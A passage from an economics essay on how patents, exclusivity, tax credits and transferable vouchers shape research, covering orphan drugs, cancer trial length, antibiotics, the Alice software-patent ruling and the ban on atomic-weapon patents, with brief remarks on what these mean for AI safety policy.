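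Neither exclusivity nor the tax credit does much for the very rarest diseases. Longer exclusivity is worth less when there are fewer patients, and a partial credit still leaves the company to pay most of the cost. Economists disagree about the remedy. Yin thinks that very small markets may need larger credits or additional help with revenue. Gamba and colleagues would rely more on subsidies, or make the reward depend on how rare the disease is. They suspect that European law has widened the gap between the rarest diseases and less rare ones by relying almost entirely on exclusivity, which lasts ten years there.

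### Drugs that companies would have made anyway

Drug prices have changed the case for the law since the period Yin studied. Bagley and colleagues report that in 2015 the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year in the United States, almost 20 times the median for other drugs. Kalydeco treats a form of cystic fibrosis that affects about one in twenty of the 30,000 Americans with the disease, yet it earned its maker $700 million in 2016. Trials of orphan drugs also cost less, because they enrol only about a third as many patients as other trials. When the profit per patient is large, a company may find a drug worth developing without the law's incentives, which then reward it for work it would have done anyway.

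Bagley and colleagues doubt that the law still leads to many new drugs, but they accept that companies would develop fewer orphan drugs without special treatment. They also point out that half of the orphan drugs approved in the United States are the first of their type, a much higher rate than among other drugs.

Humira shows how hard it is to tell a useful reward from a wasted one. The FDA first approved it in 2002 for rheumatoid arthritis, which is common, and by 2017 it was the best-selling drug in the country. Its maker, AbbVie, later won four orphan approvals for it and qualified for the same reward each time. Bagley and colleagues used insurance claims to see whether each approval changed what doctors prescribed. After the approvals for childhood arthritis and childhood Crohn's disease, spending on those patients hardly changed, perhaps because doctors were already using the drug for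 them. After the approval for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending on those patients rose from $1.75 million to more than $10 million in a year. Even that increase does not prove that the reward was necessary, since AbbVie might have run the trial without it.

Saltonstall, Ross and Kim (2024) call the Orphan Drug Act one of the most successful American laws for stimulating innovation in the life sciences. They count 38 drugs for rare diseases before 1983 and 882 by the end of 2022, covering 392 diseases. But the law's defenders also emphasize that 95 percent of the more than 7,000 known rare diseases still have no approved treatment. This is a good reason to keep paying for research on rare diseases, but a weaker defence of the law's present design, because the untreated diseases have qualified for the same rewards for decades and the rewards have not been enough.

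Bagley and colleagues would prefer to bring back a profitability test and recover the tax credit from companies whose sales exceed their forecasts. Japan already makes companies repay research subsidies when a drug's annual sales pass 100 million yen. The EU can shorten exclusivity from ten years to six if a drug proves profitable enough, but as of 2019 it had never done so. Taking back money is easier than ending exclusivity early, because competitors need time to prepare and cannot plan for an end date they don't know. But Congress gave up a profitability test in 1984, and Bagley and colleagues admit that the FDA would need more legal power, staff and economic expertise to run one.

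### How much one approval blocks

The value of exclusivity depends on its breadth as well as its length. Suppose the FDA approves a drug for adults with a rare disease, and another company then tests the same drug in children. The original law barred approval of the same drug for the "same disease or condition". The FDA took this to cover only the use it had approved, and confirmed that interpretation in a 2013 rule. It could therefore approve the second company's version for children.

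In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected that reading in Catalyst Pharmaceuticals v. Becerra and held that exclusivity covers the whole disease. The FDA had argued that the phrase was ambiguous and that the court should defer to the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Orphan Drug Act and Catalyst Pharmaceuticals, Inc., v. Becerra*. The FDA lost on the same point again in Neurelis v. Brenner, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (July 2025).

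The court's reading made the reward larger, but it also made slicing more profitable, because a company could win approval for one small group of patients and block competitors from selling the same drug to everyone else with the disease. Companies were already winning several orphan approvals for the same drug. *Market Exclusivity for Drugs with Multiple Orphan Approvals* counts 108 such drugs among the 432 orphan drugs approved from 1983 to 2017. A conference paper, *Is the Orphan Drug Act Being Used as a Loophole* (2018), puts the average gain from five approvals at 13.4 extra years of exclusivity across all of a drug's uses. On the FDA's reading, each approval protects only its own use, so competitors can still enter for older uses once their exclusivity expires.

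Congress settled the matter on 3 February 2026, as Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) explains. Exclusivity now blocks the same drug only for the "same approved use or indication within such rare disease or condition", as quoted in JD Supra's *Oliver Twisted Again*. The change also applies to drugs approved before it, so a company that invested after 2021 hoping for the wider protection will get less than it expected. The FDA now has to review its active exclusivities and work out what each one still blocks, which could take a while, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Getting its Fix*.

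## Cancer prevention, antibiotics and transferable exclusivity

Congress designed the Orphan Drug Act to redirect research. The ordinary 20-year patent may redirect it too, though nobody intended that. A drug company usually files for a patent before clinical trials begin, because a rival might file first or news of the drug might leak. If the trials take three years, the company has 17 years left to sell the drug without competition, and if they take 18, it has two.

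Cancer trials usually take longest for the patients with the best prospects, because the company normally has to show that its drug helps people live longer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for a three-year trial in men whose cancer had spread, while the National Cancer Institute, a US government agency, paid for an 18-year trial in men whose cancer had not spread.

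### What a long trial costs the inventor

The investment formula given earlier assumed that profits begin at once. If a drug reaches the market L years after the company files its patent, the monopoly is worth

p · π · (e^(−rL) − e^(−rT)) / r

where T is 20 years and the other letters mean the same as before. Take a drug that is certain to succeed and would earn $10 million a year, with a discount rate of 10 percent. With a three-year trial, the monopoly is worth about $61 million on the day of filing. With an 18-year trial it is worth about $3 million, or one-twentieth as much.

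Part of that fall is reasonable, since everybody would rather have a treatment sooner. But patients go on benefiting after the patent expires. If the drug stays useful indefinitely, the longer trial divides its value to society by only about 4.5, but its value to the company by 20. A uniform patent term that starts at filing therefore discourages inventions that are slow to prove. This particularly affects preventive measures, because it can take many years to show that a harm did not happen.

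### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

Budish and colleagues divided American cancer patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread at diagnosis. They counted the trials open to each group between 1973 and 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients with metastatic cancer (cancer that has spread to distant parts of the body), about 10 percent of whom survived for five years. About 6,000 trials enrolled patients with localised cancer, about 70 percent of whom survived that long. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

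Across the 201 groups, a 10-percentage-point higher five-year survival rate was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials. Adjusting for the number of patients raised the figure to about 11 percent.

This pattern could have other causes. Early cancers might be scientifically harder to treat, or patients and insurers might be willing to pay less for the drugs. To test this, Budish and colleagues used surrogate endpoints, which stand in for survival and can be measured sooner. For leukaemias and lymphomas, the FDA has long accepted blood cell counts and related measures as surrogate endpoints. In their data, surrogate endpoints supported 92 percent of drug approvals for these blood cancers, compared with 53 percent for other cancers. If the pattern arises because long trials deter researchers, it should disappear for blood cancers. It did, as blood cancer groups with better survival did not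 have fewer trials.

Among patients who die quickly, for whom a surrogate endpoint saves little time, blood cancers and other cancers had similar numbers of trials. If blood cancers were easier to study, they should have had more trials in this group too. This makes the explanation based on trial length more convincing, although an advantage specific to longer-lived blood cancer patients could produce the same result.

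Another test compared private and public research. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with about 9 percent fewer publicly funded trials and 13 percent fewer privately funded ones. Of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years, essentially all were public. The registry names no sponsor for about half of all trials, which matters less for this comparison unless the missing data are related to survival. The history of cancer prevention fits the same pattern, since all six preventive drugs that regulators had approved relied either on a surrogate endpoint or on publicly funded trials.

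Budish and colleagues also estimated what shorter trials might have achieved. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers. If the others had followed the same pattern, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, adding about one year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, the gain would have been about 890,000 life-years. This estimate is very rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 70,000 to 1.7 million. It also covers the whole benefit of faster trials, including extra public research, so it is not an estimate of the harm done by patents.

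### Patents or impatient firms

Short-sighted firms could produce the same pattern even if patent law played no part. Suppose managers discount the future at 15 percent a year, but the right rate for society is 10 percent. Even if patents never expired, managers would value the drug with the 18-year trial at about a tenth of the one with the three-year trial, while society would value it at more than a fifth. Budish and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which cause matters more.

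Starting the patent term when the product reaches the market would remove the part of the distortion caused by patents, but not the part caused by impatience. American law already goes partway toward this. Qualifying drugs get back half a year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five years, and since 2010 certain biologic drugs have had 12 years of exclusivity from approval. Budish and colleagues would go further and give the longest protection after launch to the inventions that take longest to reach the market.

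Subsidies and surrogate endpoints help whichever explanation is right, but a bad surrogate would reward drugs that don't work. For example, levels of a protein called PSA rise with the extent of prostate cancer, but a drug that lowers PSA may not prolong life. Finding good surrogates is a poor commercial investment because competitors can use them too. The Framingham Heart Study, a federally funded project that ran for decades, identified high blood pressure and cholesterol as major risks for heart disease. Companies later used both measures to win approval for most of the main heart drugs.

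### Antibiotics kept in reserve

New antibiotics have a different problem because doctors should use them as little as possible. Bacteria become resistant to drugs that people use heavily, so hospitals keep the newest ones for infections that nothing else can cure. A new antibiotic can therefore be extremely valuable to society but hardly sell. According to *The Next Frontier*, most antibiotics reach peak sales of only $100 million to $500 million a year, compared with more than $1 billion for a new cancer drug.

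The US Congress tried to improve the return with the Generating Antibiotic Incentives Now (GAIN) Act of 2012, which created the five extra years of exclusivity mentioned earlier. A qualifying new chemical gets ten years in total and faster review.

Those extra years often add no protection because, as *The future of antibiotics* explains, the exclusivity runs at the same time as the patent. A drug that reaches the market with at least ten years of patent life left gains nothing, and one with eight years left gains two years. The act can make a large difference only to drugs whose patents have nearly run out.

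Even a real extension of exclusivity brings in revenue late. If trials take eight years and the discount rate is 10 percent, a dollar earned in the tenth year after approval is worth about 17 cents to a company deciding whether to begin trials. The extra years also add little revenue because annual sales are small to start with.

The 2023 review *Challenges and opportunities for incentivising antibiotic research and development in Europe* concluded that the evidence so far suggested the GAIN incentives had not significantly influenced antibiotic research. *Addressing antimicrobial resistance* cites a World Health Organization count of only 12 antibiotics approved since 2017, most of them from existing classes. This count is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many drugs companies would have developed without the act. The eligibility criteria described in *Designing eligibility and evaluation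 criteria for antibacterial pull incentives* may help explain why most of the drugs came from existing classes, because they concern the infection a drug can treat and don't require it to work in a new way.

### Vouchers that companies can sell

If a product's own sales are too small to reward its inventor, a government can offer a right that is valuable for another product. The United States does this with priority review vouchers. A company earns one by winning approval for a drug against a tropical disease, a rare childhood disease or a public health threat such as a biological weapon. It can use the voucher to get faster review of another drug, or sell it to another company. GAO's *Drug Development* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, lists target times of six months for a priority review and ten months for a standard one.

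A drug that earns $600 million a year in profit makes $200 million in four months, so its owner could pay nearly that much for a voucher. Actual prices are in this range. RAPS's *Regulatory Explainer* records sales at about $80 million and $111 million, the second to a company that wanted a faster review for an anaemia drug. More recently, Denali Therapeutics agreed to sell one for $195 million, according to RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*, and Egetis Therapeutics agreed to sell one granted in September 2026 for $190 million.

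Such a price can change a decision that no length of exclusivity would. In the earlier example, a project that costs $60 million and would earn only $1 million a year was not worth starting. If approval after eight years also brought a voucher worth $190 million, the voucher would be worth about $85 million at the start, and the company would go ahead. It would still decline if it thought the chance of success was only one in two. The idea is appealing for AI safety because the reward no longer depends on the product's own customers.

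The evidence that vouchers have worked is poor. GAO found few studies, and those it found reported little or no effect on drug development. All seven drug developers that GAO interviewed said vouchers were a factor in their decisions, but they also stood to gain from the programme. The effect of vouchers on drugs for rare childhood diseases is particularly hard to judge because those drugs often also qualify for the Orphan Drug Act's incentives.

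Some vouchers may have rewarded work that companies had already done. Critics told GAO that the tropical disease programme in particular did not encourage innovation, and suggested limiting awards to drugs new to the global market (RAPS, 2020). Without that limit, a company can earn a voucher by bringing to the United States a drug already used elsewhere. A breakthrough also earns the same reward as a modest improvement.

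The government pays no cash for a voucher, but other people bear the burden. The buyer recovers the price from earlier sales of its own drug, so insurers and patients pay for that drug sooner, though they also get it sooner. FDA staff have to hurry a review because a company bought the right to it, regardless of medical need. The FDA opposed an earlier renewal of the childhood disease programme, according to Pink Sheet's *Review Voucher Program For Rare Pediatric Diseases Should Not Be Reauthorized*. The agency complained of the workload, saw no evidence that the vouchers had led to new treatments, and suggested that exclusivity might work better.

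Faster reviews could also be less reliable. The consumer group CSPI (2026) cites research finding that, among drugs approved between 1997 and 2014, those that went through the FDA's faster pathways had a 38 percent higher rate of later changes to their safety labels. But these pathways include many drugs without vouchers, and drugs for serious diseases may carry more unknown risks anyway, so the finding does not show that vouchers are dangerous.

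Congress let the voucher programme for rare childhood diseases lapse in December 2024 but revived it on 3 February 2026. The FDA may now award these vouchers until 30 September 2029, according to FDA Law Blog's *Rare Disease Month Developments* (2026). Fierce Pharma's *FDA’s rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill* (2026) reports that the agency had awarded 63 vouchers for 47 diseases by the time of the renewal. The law that revived the programme also requires GAO to study whether it works, according to Akin's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* (2026).

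The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher is a separate FDA scheme, and companies cannot sell its vouchers. McGovern (2026) writes in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the agency has awarded none since its commissioner left in May, though the US health department says the pilot continues.

### Europe's exclusivity voucher for antibiotics

The European Union has chosen a transferable right that directly delays competition. Under its new medicines law, the developer of a priority antibiotic can receive a voucher for 12 more months of data protection, the period when generic manufacturers may not rely on the original company's trial data to get their own versions approved. According to CMS's *EU Pharma Package*, the developer can use the voucher once, for the antibiotic or for another medicine authorised at EU level, including another company's.

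Health systems and patients who buy the other medicine pay for this reward, because they wait up to a year longer for cheap generics. If they spend €400 million a year on the medicine and generic competition would have halved that, a full year's delay costs them €200 million. The company that buys the voucher will pay the antibiotic's developer no more than the extra profit it expects, and it keeps any profit above the price it paid. For example, people with high cholesterol could end up paying for antibiotic research, with some of their money going to the maker of the cholesterol drug.

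European governments moved to limit the cost of the vouchers. The European Commission had proposed up to ten, and the Council, which represents the member states, cut the number to five over 15 years, according to Bird & Bird's *Council adopts its position on EU pharmaceutical law reform*. Companies also may not use a voucher for a medicine whose annual sales exceeded €490 million in the preceding four years. The Council of the EU (2025) calls this the "blockbuster clause" and says it limits the potential impact on national health budgets.

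A medicine's sales may rise above the limit before the voucher's extra year begins. A company has to use the voucher in the fifth or sixth year of the medicine's data protection, which normally lasts eight years, so the extra year begins at least two years after the sales check. The limit also makes the voucher less attractive to developers, because it excludes the medicines for which the voucher would be worth most. The extra year is worth nothing for a medicine whose patent keeps competitors out for longer. The same weakness undermined the GAIN Act, but a developer with a voucher can look for a buyer whose patent expires early.

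The European Parliament wanted vouchers of six, nine or 12 months, depending on how urgently doctors need drugs against the target bacterium, according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Council adopts position on EU pharma package*. That would have tied the reward more closely to the antibiotic's value, but the final law gives every recipient 12 months.

Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026. The EU published the law on 3 December, and it enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). So nobody has earned a voucher yet, and the voucher's effect on research is unknown.

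The law also lets member states join a subscription scheme, which pays manufacturers to keep an antibiotic available no matter how little doctors use it. *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (German Center for Infection Research, 2026) presents subscriptions and vouchers as complementary, because a voucher rewards development but does not keep a drug with few sales on the market. A subscription puts the cost in a public budget, where it is easier to see and oppose. In the United States, the PASTEUR Act would have spent $6 billion on similar contracts, but by 2023 Congress had not passed it, partly because of concerns about the cost.

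## Software patents before and after the Alice ruling

The drug laws gave extra protection to selected products, whereas the Alice ruling in 2014 weakened patents across much of the American software industry. If software companies depended on patents, research and investment should have moved elsewhere afterwards.

### How courts opened patents to software and then narrowed them

American law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, and for a long time this rule kept most software from being patented. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a patent on a method of converting numbers into binary form, and in 1978 it rejected one on a formula for setting alarm limits in a chemical process. In 1981 it ruled that an invention can still be patentable if it involves an abstract idea. Bessen and Maskin (2009), in *Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation*, date the effective start of software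 patenting to a series of court decisions in the mid-1980s and 1990s. In 1998 the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, confirmed that companies could also patent methods of doing business. *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms* describes the growth of software patenting in the 1990s as extraordinary.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed these patents in *Alice Corporation Pty. Ltd. v. CLS Bank International et al* (2014). Alice owned patents on a computerised way to reduce the risk that only one side of a financial trade pays what it owes. In Alice's method, a third party keeps its own copy of each side's accounts, allows only the trades that both can afford, and at the end of the day tells the banks to carry them out. CLS Bank, which runs a global network for currency trades, sued in 2007 to have the patents declared invalid.

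The justices unanimously agreed with CLS Bank and applied a two-step test. A judge first asks whether the patent is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it is, the judge asks whether the rest of the claim adds an "inventive concept" that makes it significantly more than a patent on the idea itself. Alice's patents failed both steps because settling trades through a middleman is an old commercial practice and the computer did only routine work. The justices noted that the patents did not claim to improve the computer itself or any other technology. They based the rule on the concern that a monopoly on basic ideas might impede innovation more than it promotes it.

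The justices did not define "abstract", so it is often hard to predict which patents will survive. The Federal Circuit's ten judges had earlier split five to five on some of Alice's claims. One of them, Judge Moore, warned that the case was the "death of hundreds of thousands" of patents (quoted in Daily, 2017, *Alice's Aftermath*).

Courts struck down far fewer patents than that. *Patent Protection and Innovative Entrepreneurship* (Lamberova and Ananyev, 2024) reports that federal courts invalidated 781 patents wholly or partly in the next five years, and that such decisions became more than eleven times as common as in the five years before. The patent office had a wider effect. *Intellectual Property Protection Lost and Competition* (Acikalin, Caskurlu and colleagues, 2024) reports that examiners cited Alice in rejecting 36 percent of the 2013 applications in commerce and data processing,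 and estimates that by 2017 the ruling was preventing about 3,200 patents a year in the 20 most affected fields. The office relaxed its guidelines in 2019.

Some of the largest owners of software patents had asked for this result. Google, Amazon and Facebook argued in a 2014 brief to the Supreme Court that "abstract software patents have become a plague on computer-related industries" (quoted in Calvin and Leung, 2020, *Who owns artificial intelligence?*). They said the industry had flourished before the Federal Circuit allowed such patents, and that the patents blocked people from developing specific applications of general ideas.

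These companies went on collecting patents. A Google patent lawyer explained in 2013 that a company needs a large portfolio so that it can countersue, and compared the situation to "mutually assured destruction". Everyone would therefore save money if nobody could get the patents, but a company that already has money, customers and data would give up less than a newcomer would. Not all large companies took the same side, though, as IBM supported Alice.

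### When each invention builds on the last

James Bessen and Eric Maskin provide a theoretical basis for the brief's argument. The usual case for patents treats each invention as a separate project. Bessen and Maskin instead consider fields where each invention builds on the one before, as Excel built on Lotus 1-2-3 and Lotus 1-2-3 on VisiCalc. They also assume that different firms try different approaches, so two firms are more likely than one to find the next step.

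A simplified version shows why this changes the result. Suppose a firm working alone has a 60 percent chance of finding each next step, and the sequence ends when nobody finds it. The firm will then produce on average

0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 1.5

further inventions. If a second firm independently tries another approach with the same chance of success, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 84 percent, and the average rises to 0.84 / 0.16, or 5.25 further inventions.

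The original inventor can also earn more without patents. Suppose each invention is worth $10 million and each attempt costs a firm $1 million. An inventor whose patents keep the other firm out earns $10 million from the first invention and $15 million from later ones, and spends $2.5 million on attempts, which leaves $22.5 million. Without patents, the two firms split every market equally. The inventor earns $5 million from the first invention and about $26.3 million from later ones, and spends about $6.3 million on attempts, which leaves $25 million. If each attempt cost $2 million instead, the inventor would do better with patents, but society would still get fewer inventions than without them.

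This argument holds only if imitation is slow or costly enough that an inventor without a patent still earns something. If anyone could copy a program perfectly on the day of its release, the first firm would earn nothing and might never write it. Bessen and Maskin think software meets this condition, because imitators need specialised knowledge and the first firm has a head start. They mention that Apple greeted IBM's first personal computer in 1981 with full-page advertisements that read "Welcome, IBM. Seriously."

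A patent owner who is willing to sell licences may still block good improvements, because the owner may not know what an improvement is worth. Suppose it would earn its developer either $10 million or $2 million, with equal probability, and only the developer knows which. Any developer would accept a fee of $2 million, but the owner can make $5 million on average by charging $10 million, which a developer would accept half the time. The owner therefore asks for $10 million, and half of the improvements never happen.

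Patents can also help later inventors. When an invention is unpatented, two firms that could build on it may each hold back for fear that the other will get there first. A patent owner can avoid this by licensing only one of them. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) shows that patents can help or hinder later invention overall, depending on how uncertain the owner is about the value of the improvement and how costly a race would be.

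Bessen and Maskin's evidence from software comes from an earlier study by Bessen and Robert Hunt, which found that after courts strengthened software patents, the firms that acquired most of them reduced their research spending relative to sales. Bessen and Hunt's interpretation, that patents replaced research, is open to dispute because the ratio falls whenever sales grow faster than research, and firms that chose to build up patents may have differed in many other ways. The result also depends on which patents count as software patents, a classification Lamberova and Ananyev call challenging because every kind of industry uses computer programs.

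### When a court strikes down a patent

Galasso and Schankerman found a better way to test whether patents block later work. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each patent case at the Federal Circuit, and the share of votes each judge cast to invalidate patents ranged from 24 to 76 percent. If three judges each vote against patents 30 percent of the time, and vote independently, a majority will strike down about 22 percent of them. Three judges who do so 60 percent of the time will strike down about 65 percent. Whether a borderline patent survives therefore depends partly on which judges are drawn, and the draw is unrelated to how promising the technology is.

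"Patents and Cumulative Innovation" examined 1,357 court decisions on patent validity from 1983 to 2008 and counted how often later patents by other owners cited the disputed one. Applicants have to cite relevant earlier patents even after a court has invalidated them. Invalidating a patent raised later citations to it by about 50 percent. The rise began only after two years, which suggests that it came more from new research than from publicity about the case. Invalidation had no effect on citations to patents more than 15 years old, which had little time left to block other inventors.

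Their estimates imply that citations rose by 178 percent in computers and communications, 203 percent in electronics, and 320 percent in medical instruments and biotechnology, while drugs, chemicals and mechanical inventions showed no significant effect. The electronics result is the least secure, because the effect disappeared when they analysed that field separately. Products in the fields with large effects typically rely on many patents owned by many different firms, so a developer has to negotiate with several of them. The effect came entirely from large firms' patents, and it worked by bringing in more small inventors.

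These patents were unusually valuable, since only about one in 2,000 reaches such a decision, and even most of these showed no measurable effect. Evidence from genetics is also mixed. Galasso and Schankerman cite two earlier studies in which intellectual property reduced later genetic and biomedical research by 20 to 40 percent. Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, using the assignment of applications to different patent examiners, found that gene patents had little effect on later research. These findings are compatible if only a minority of patents block later work, but they make it risky to apply the 50 percent figure to patents in general.

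Owners may also do less research when their patents weaken. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2024), in *When does patent protection spur cumulative research within firms?*, studied research-active public companies between 1990 and 2015. When a patent gave less protection, its owner did less follow-on research, as measured by the company's citations to its own scientific article related to the patent. Galasso and Schankerman's main measure leaves out the owner's citations, so it would not capture this decline. The studies suggest that weaker patents shift later research from owners to outsiders, and the outsiders' gain may be large in computing.

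Neither study shows what happens if inventors know from the start that they will get no patent. When a court strikes down a patent, the invention already exists, so later inventors benefit without any loss of incentive to make the first discovery. A change in the rules for a whole field, such as Alice, affects both later inventors and the incentive to make first discoveries.

### Lawsuits by patent assertion entities

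Patents can also discourage research by companies that did not know they were building on someone else's invention. A patent assertion entity makes no products, so the threat of a countersuit does not deter it. It can also collect money without going to court. Lamberova and Ananyev mention one firm, MPHJ, that sent more than 16,000 companies letters demanding payment in 2012 and 2013 but never filed a lawsuit.

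Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, in *Patent Trolls*, compared companies that settled with such firms or lost to them in court with similar companies, including some whose cases were dismissed. They estimate that the companies that settled or lost cut research spending by more than 25 percent on average. These firms tended to sue companies with plenty of cash, and companies with small legal teams or other ongoing lawsuits, apparently with little regard to whether they had infringed. This comparison is weaker than one based on the random assignment of cases to judges, because a company with ambitious research plans may fight harder and win, while a company already in decline may prefer to settle and would have cut its research anyway.

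Defenders of patent assertion entities argue that they let small inventors earn money from patents they could not afford to enforce. Kiebzak, Rafert and Tucker (2015), in *The Effect of Patent Litigation and Patent Assertion Entities on Entrepreneurial Activity*, found that venture capital investment rose with the number of patents in litigation up to a point and then fell. The relationship was strongest for technology patents and negligible for drugs. This is only a correlation, but it leaves some room for the defenders' argument because it is consistent with some enforcement helping new companies and too much harming them.

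Alice gave the targets of these suits a cheap defence, because a court can often apply the test before the expensive stages of a case. However, the ruling did not single out patent assertion entities. Lemley and Zyontz (2021), in *Does Alice Target Patent Trolls?*, studied five years of decisions and found that outcomes differed greatly by type of owner. According to IPWatchdog's *Study Suggests Individuals and Startups More Likely to Face Invalidity Under Alice* (2020), individual inventors and startups were more likely to lose their patents. Court decisions show only part of the ruling's effect, because they leave out suits that were never filed.

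Patent litigation still attracts investors. *The Venture Capital Model Applied to Litigation Funding* (2025) cites estimates that outside funders back 30 percent of American patent cases, up from almost none in the early 2000s.

### Large and small companies after Alice

Acikalin and colleagues studied companies whose existing patents Alice had weakened. They trained a language model on applications that examiners had rejected because of the ruling and on similar applications that had succeeded. The model classed 17 percent of 642,678 older patents as likely to fail in court. The researchers counted a company as heavily exposed if its doubtful patents were valuable relative to its sales. Their difference-in-differences comparison covers 3,402 public companies, from 2011–13 to 2015–17.

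Large companies here are those with more assets than the median company in their line of business. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which is a big increase because most companies had very little exposure.

| Outcome | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Patents relative to sales | −51% | −68% |
| Research spending relative to sales | No significant change | +93% |
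| Operating profit relative to sales | No significant change | −31 percentage points |
| Market value relative to book value | No significant change | −13% |
| Patent lawsuits against the company | Fell | No clear change |
| Purchases of companies with patents, relative to sales | −19% | No significant change |

Small companies lost profits and value but spent more on research. Acikalin and colleagues think they were trying to escape new competition by developing products that rivals had not yet copied. In Landau (2018), a lawyer for a technology industry association argues instead that research spending rose after Alice because companies no longer had to spend so much on defensive patents. The table fits the competition explanation better. Large companies faced fewer lawsuits and should have saved the most, yet their research did not increase.

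The size of the increase is uncertain. It fell from 93 to 56 percent when Acikalin and colleagues measured the importance of patents by citations instead of estimated dollar value. Both exposure and research are measured relative to sales, so young companies with few sales can have extreme values of both. The increase in research may also explain part of the fall in profits, because companies normally deduct research costs when they calculate operating profit. But even if the true increase was much smaller, these results show no sign that companies abandoned research when they lost protection.

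Large companies did fairly well. Their sales grew slightly faster, and they bought fewer companies that owned patents, perhaps because they could now copy a small company's technology without buying the company. This agrees with the position Google and Amazon had taken before the ruling, but it seems to contradict Galasso and Schankerman, who found that small inventors gained when patents fell. The results differ because of whose patents disappeared. Alice helped small developers by removing large companies' patents that were in their way, but it also hurt them by removing their own.

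### Whether capital left software

The small companies in that study were already listed on the stock market, but Acikalin and colleagues also looked at startups in similar lines of business. After Alice, startups similar to an exposed small company raised about twice as much first-round venture capital, relative to that company's sales, as before. If weaker patents had made software a bad investment, the clearest sign should have been a shortage of money for startups.

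Lamberova and Ananyev found less encouraging results for startups that relied on software, which raised less venture capital after Alice, mainly in later rounds, and were less likely to be acquired. But fewer closed, and more went public. Lamberova and Ananyev suggest that the startups survived because they could better defend themselves against lawsuits. Requests for courts to declare software patents invalid rose sharply, but requests for rulings of non-infringement did not.

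*Patent Protection and Software Firm Financing* (Helmers and Love, 2025) found that, among software startups with patents, those more exposed to Alice did no better or worse at raising money or finding a buyer than those less exposed.

The two startup studies make different comparisons. Helmers and Love compare software startups with one another, so they would miss the effect if investors became equally wary of all software patents. Lamberova and Ananyev treat all software patents as affected, so they would catch that effect, but they could also mistake another change in the software business after 2014 for an effect of the ruling. Their result for later rounds is compatible with the rise in first-round money that Acikalin and colleagues found. Investors may have been willing to back new entrants but less willing to pay for a startup's growth once a large company could copy its product.

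Patents may never have mattered much to early investors in software. *Do Patents Drive Investment in Software?* found no evidence that getting a patent helped business-method startups attract early venture capital, or that it made a later sale or share offering more likely. *Patents, Thickets, and the Financing of Early-Stage Firms* found that software startups waited longer for their first venture capital in markets crowded with other people's patents. Calvin and Leung point out that AI, whose patents mostly count as software patents, attracted heavy investment while companies were unsure what they could protect.

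The evidence therefore suggests that capital moved between kinds of software company rather than leaving the field. New entrants and large companies gained relative to small established ones. It is harder to say whether software as a whole advanced faster, because nobody can observe the same industry without the ruling, but these studies give little reason to think it slowed down.

Alice also did not steer research towards safer technology. Eligibility under its test depends on how abstract a claim is, regardless of what the invention does. Acikalin and colleagues cite research showing that rejections on eligibility grounds also rose for cryptography and security, a field that includes many protective inventions.

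Apart from the fall in patenting, the clearest change in behaviour was a move towards secrecy. Small exposed companies mentioned non-disclosure agreements about 46 percent more often in their annual reports, relative to their average before the ruling, while large companies showed no significant change. Moser's watchmakers had relied on secrecy for the same reason. Refusing patents on dangerous software could therefore leave the research going at much the same speed while making it harder for outsiders to see.

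## Atomic weapons, secrecy orders and inventions refused as immoral

The Alice test did not depend on an invention's dangers, but governments have sometimes withheld patents because of such dangers. The United States refuses patents on atomic weapons and keeps some other patent applications secret, while European patent offices refuse patents on inventions whose use would be immoral.

### Patents on the atomic bomb

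During the Second World War, the US government tried to control atomic energy by owning the patents on it. Everyone working on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to assign their rights in any atomic invention to the government. Picker (2014) quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson as saying that the partner countries had the same rule. In a radio report carried by WVIA (2008), the historian Alex Wellerstein describes the patent programme as an attempt to get "a patent monopoly on an entire brand new industry".

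Officials worried that scientists who owned patents would try to control how others used their inventions, and that an inventor elsewhere might patent something first. The physicist Leo Szilard had filed a patent on nuclear chain reactions before the project began and wanted payment for it. In a 2014 interview with MIRI, an AI safety research institute, Wellerstein explains that physicists of Szilard's generation had just begun using patents to assert control over their work. Szilard eventually signed over his rights, according to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*.

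Picker points out that nobody could have expected an enemy to respect these patents. He agrees with Wellerstein that the government mainly wanted control of the field after the war. Publishing the applications would have given away the bomb's design, so the project used an obscure law to file them in secret, without examination. Wellerstein lists one application on plutonium that dates from 1945 and became a patent only in 1965.

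Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) explains that patents mattered to officials because the bomb was new and almost no other rules applied to it. He thinks patents now seem an inadequate and perhaps unnecessary way to control such weapons.

### The ban in the Atomic Energy Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and set heavy penalties for revealing atomic secrets. It also ended patents on inventions useful only for producing that material or for using it in a weapon, according to the text in NSA's *New Laws*. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licence and narrowed the ban to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons. That version, which is still in force in the U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports*, revoked existing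 patents on such inventions and provided compensation for their owners.

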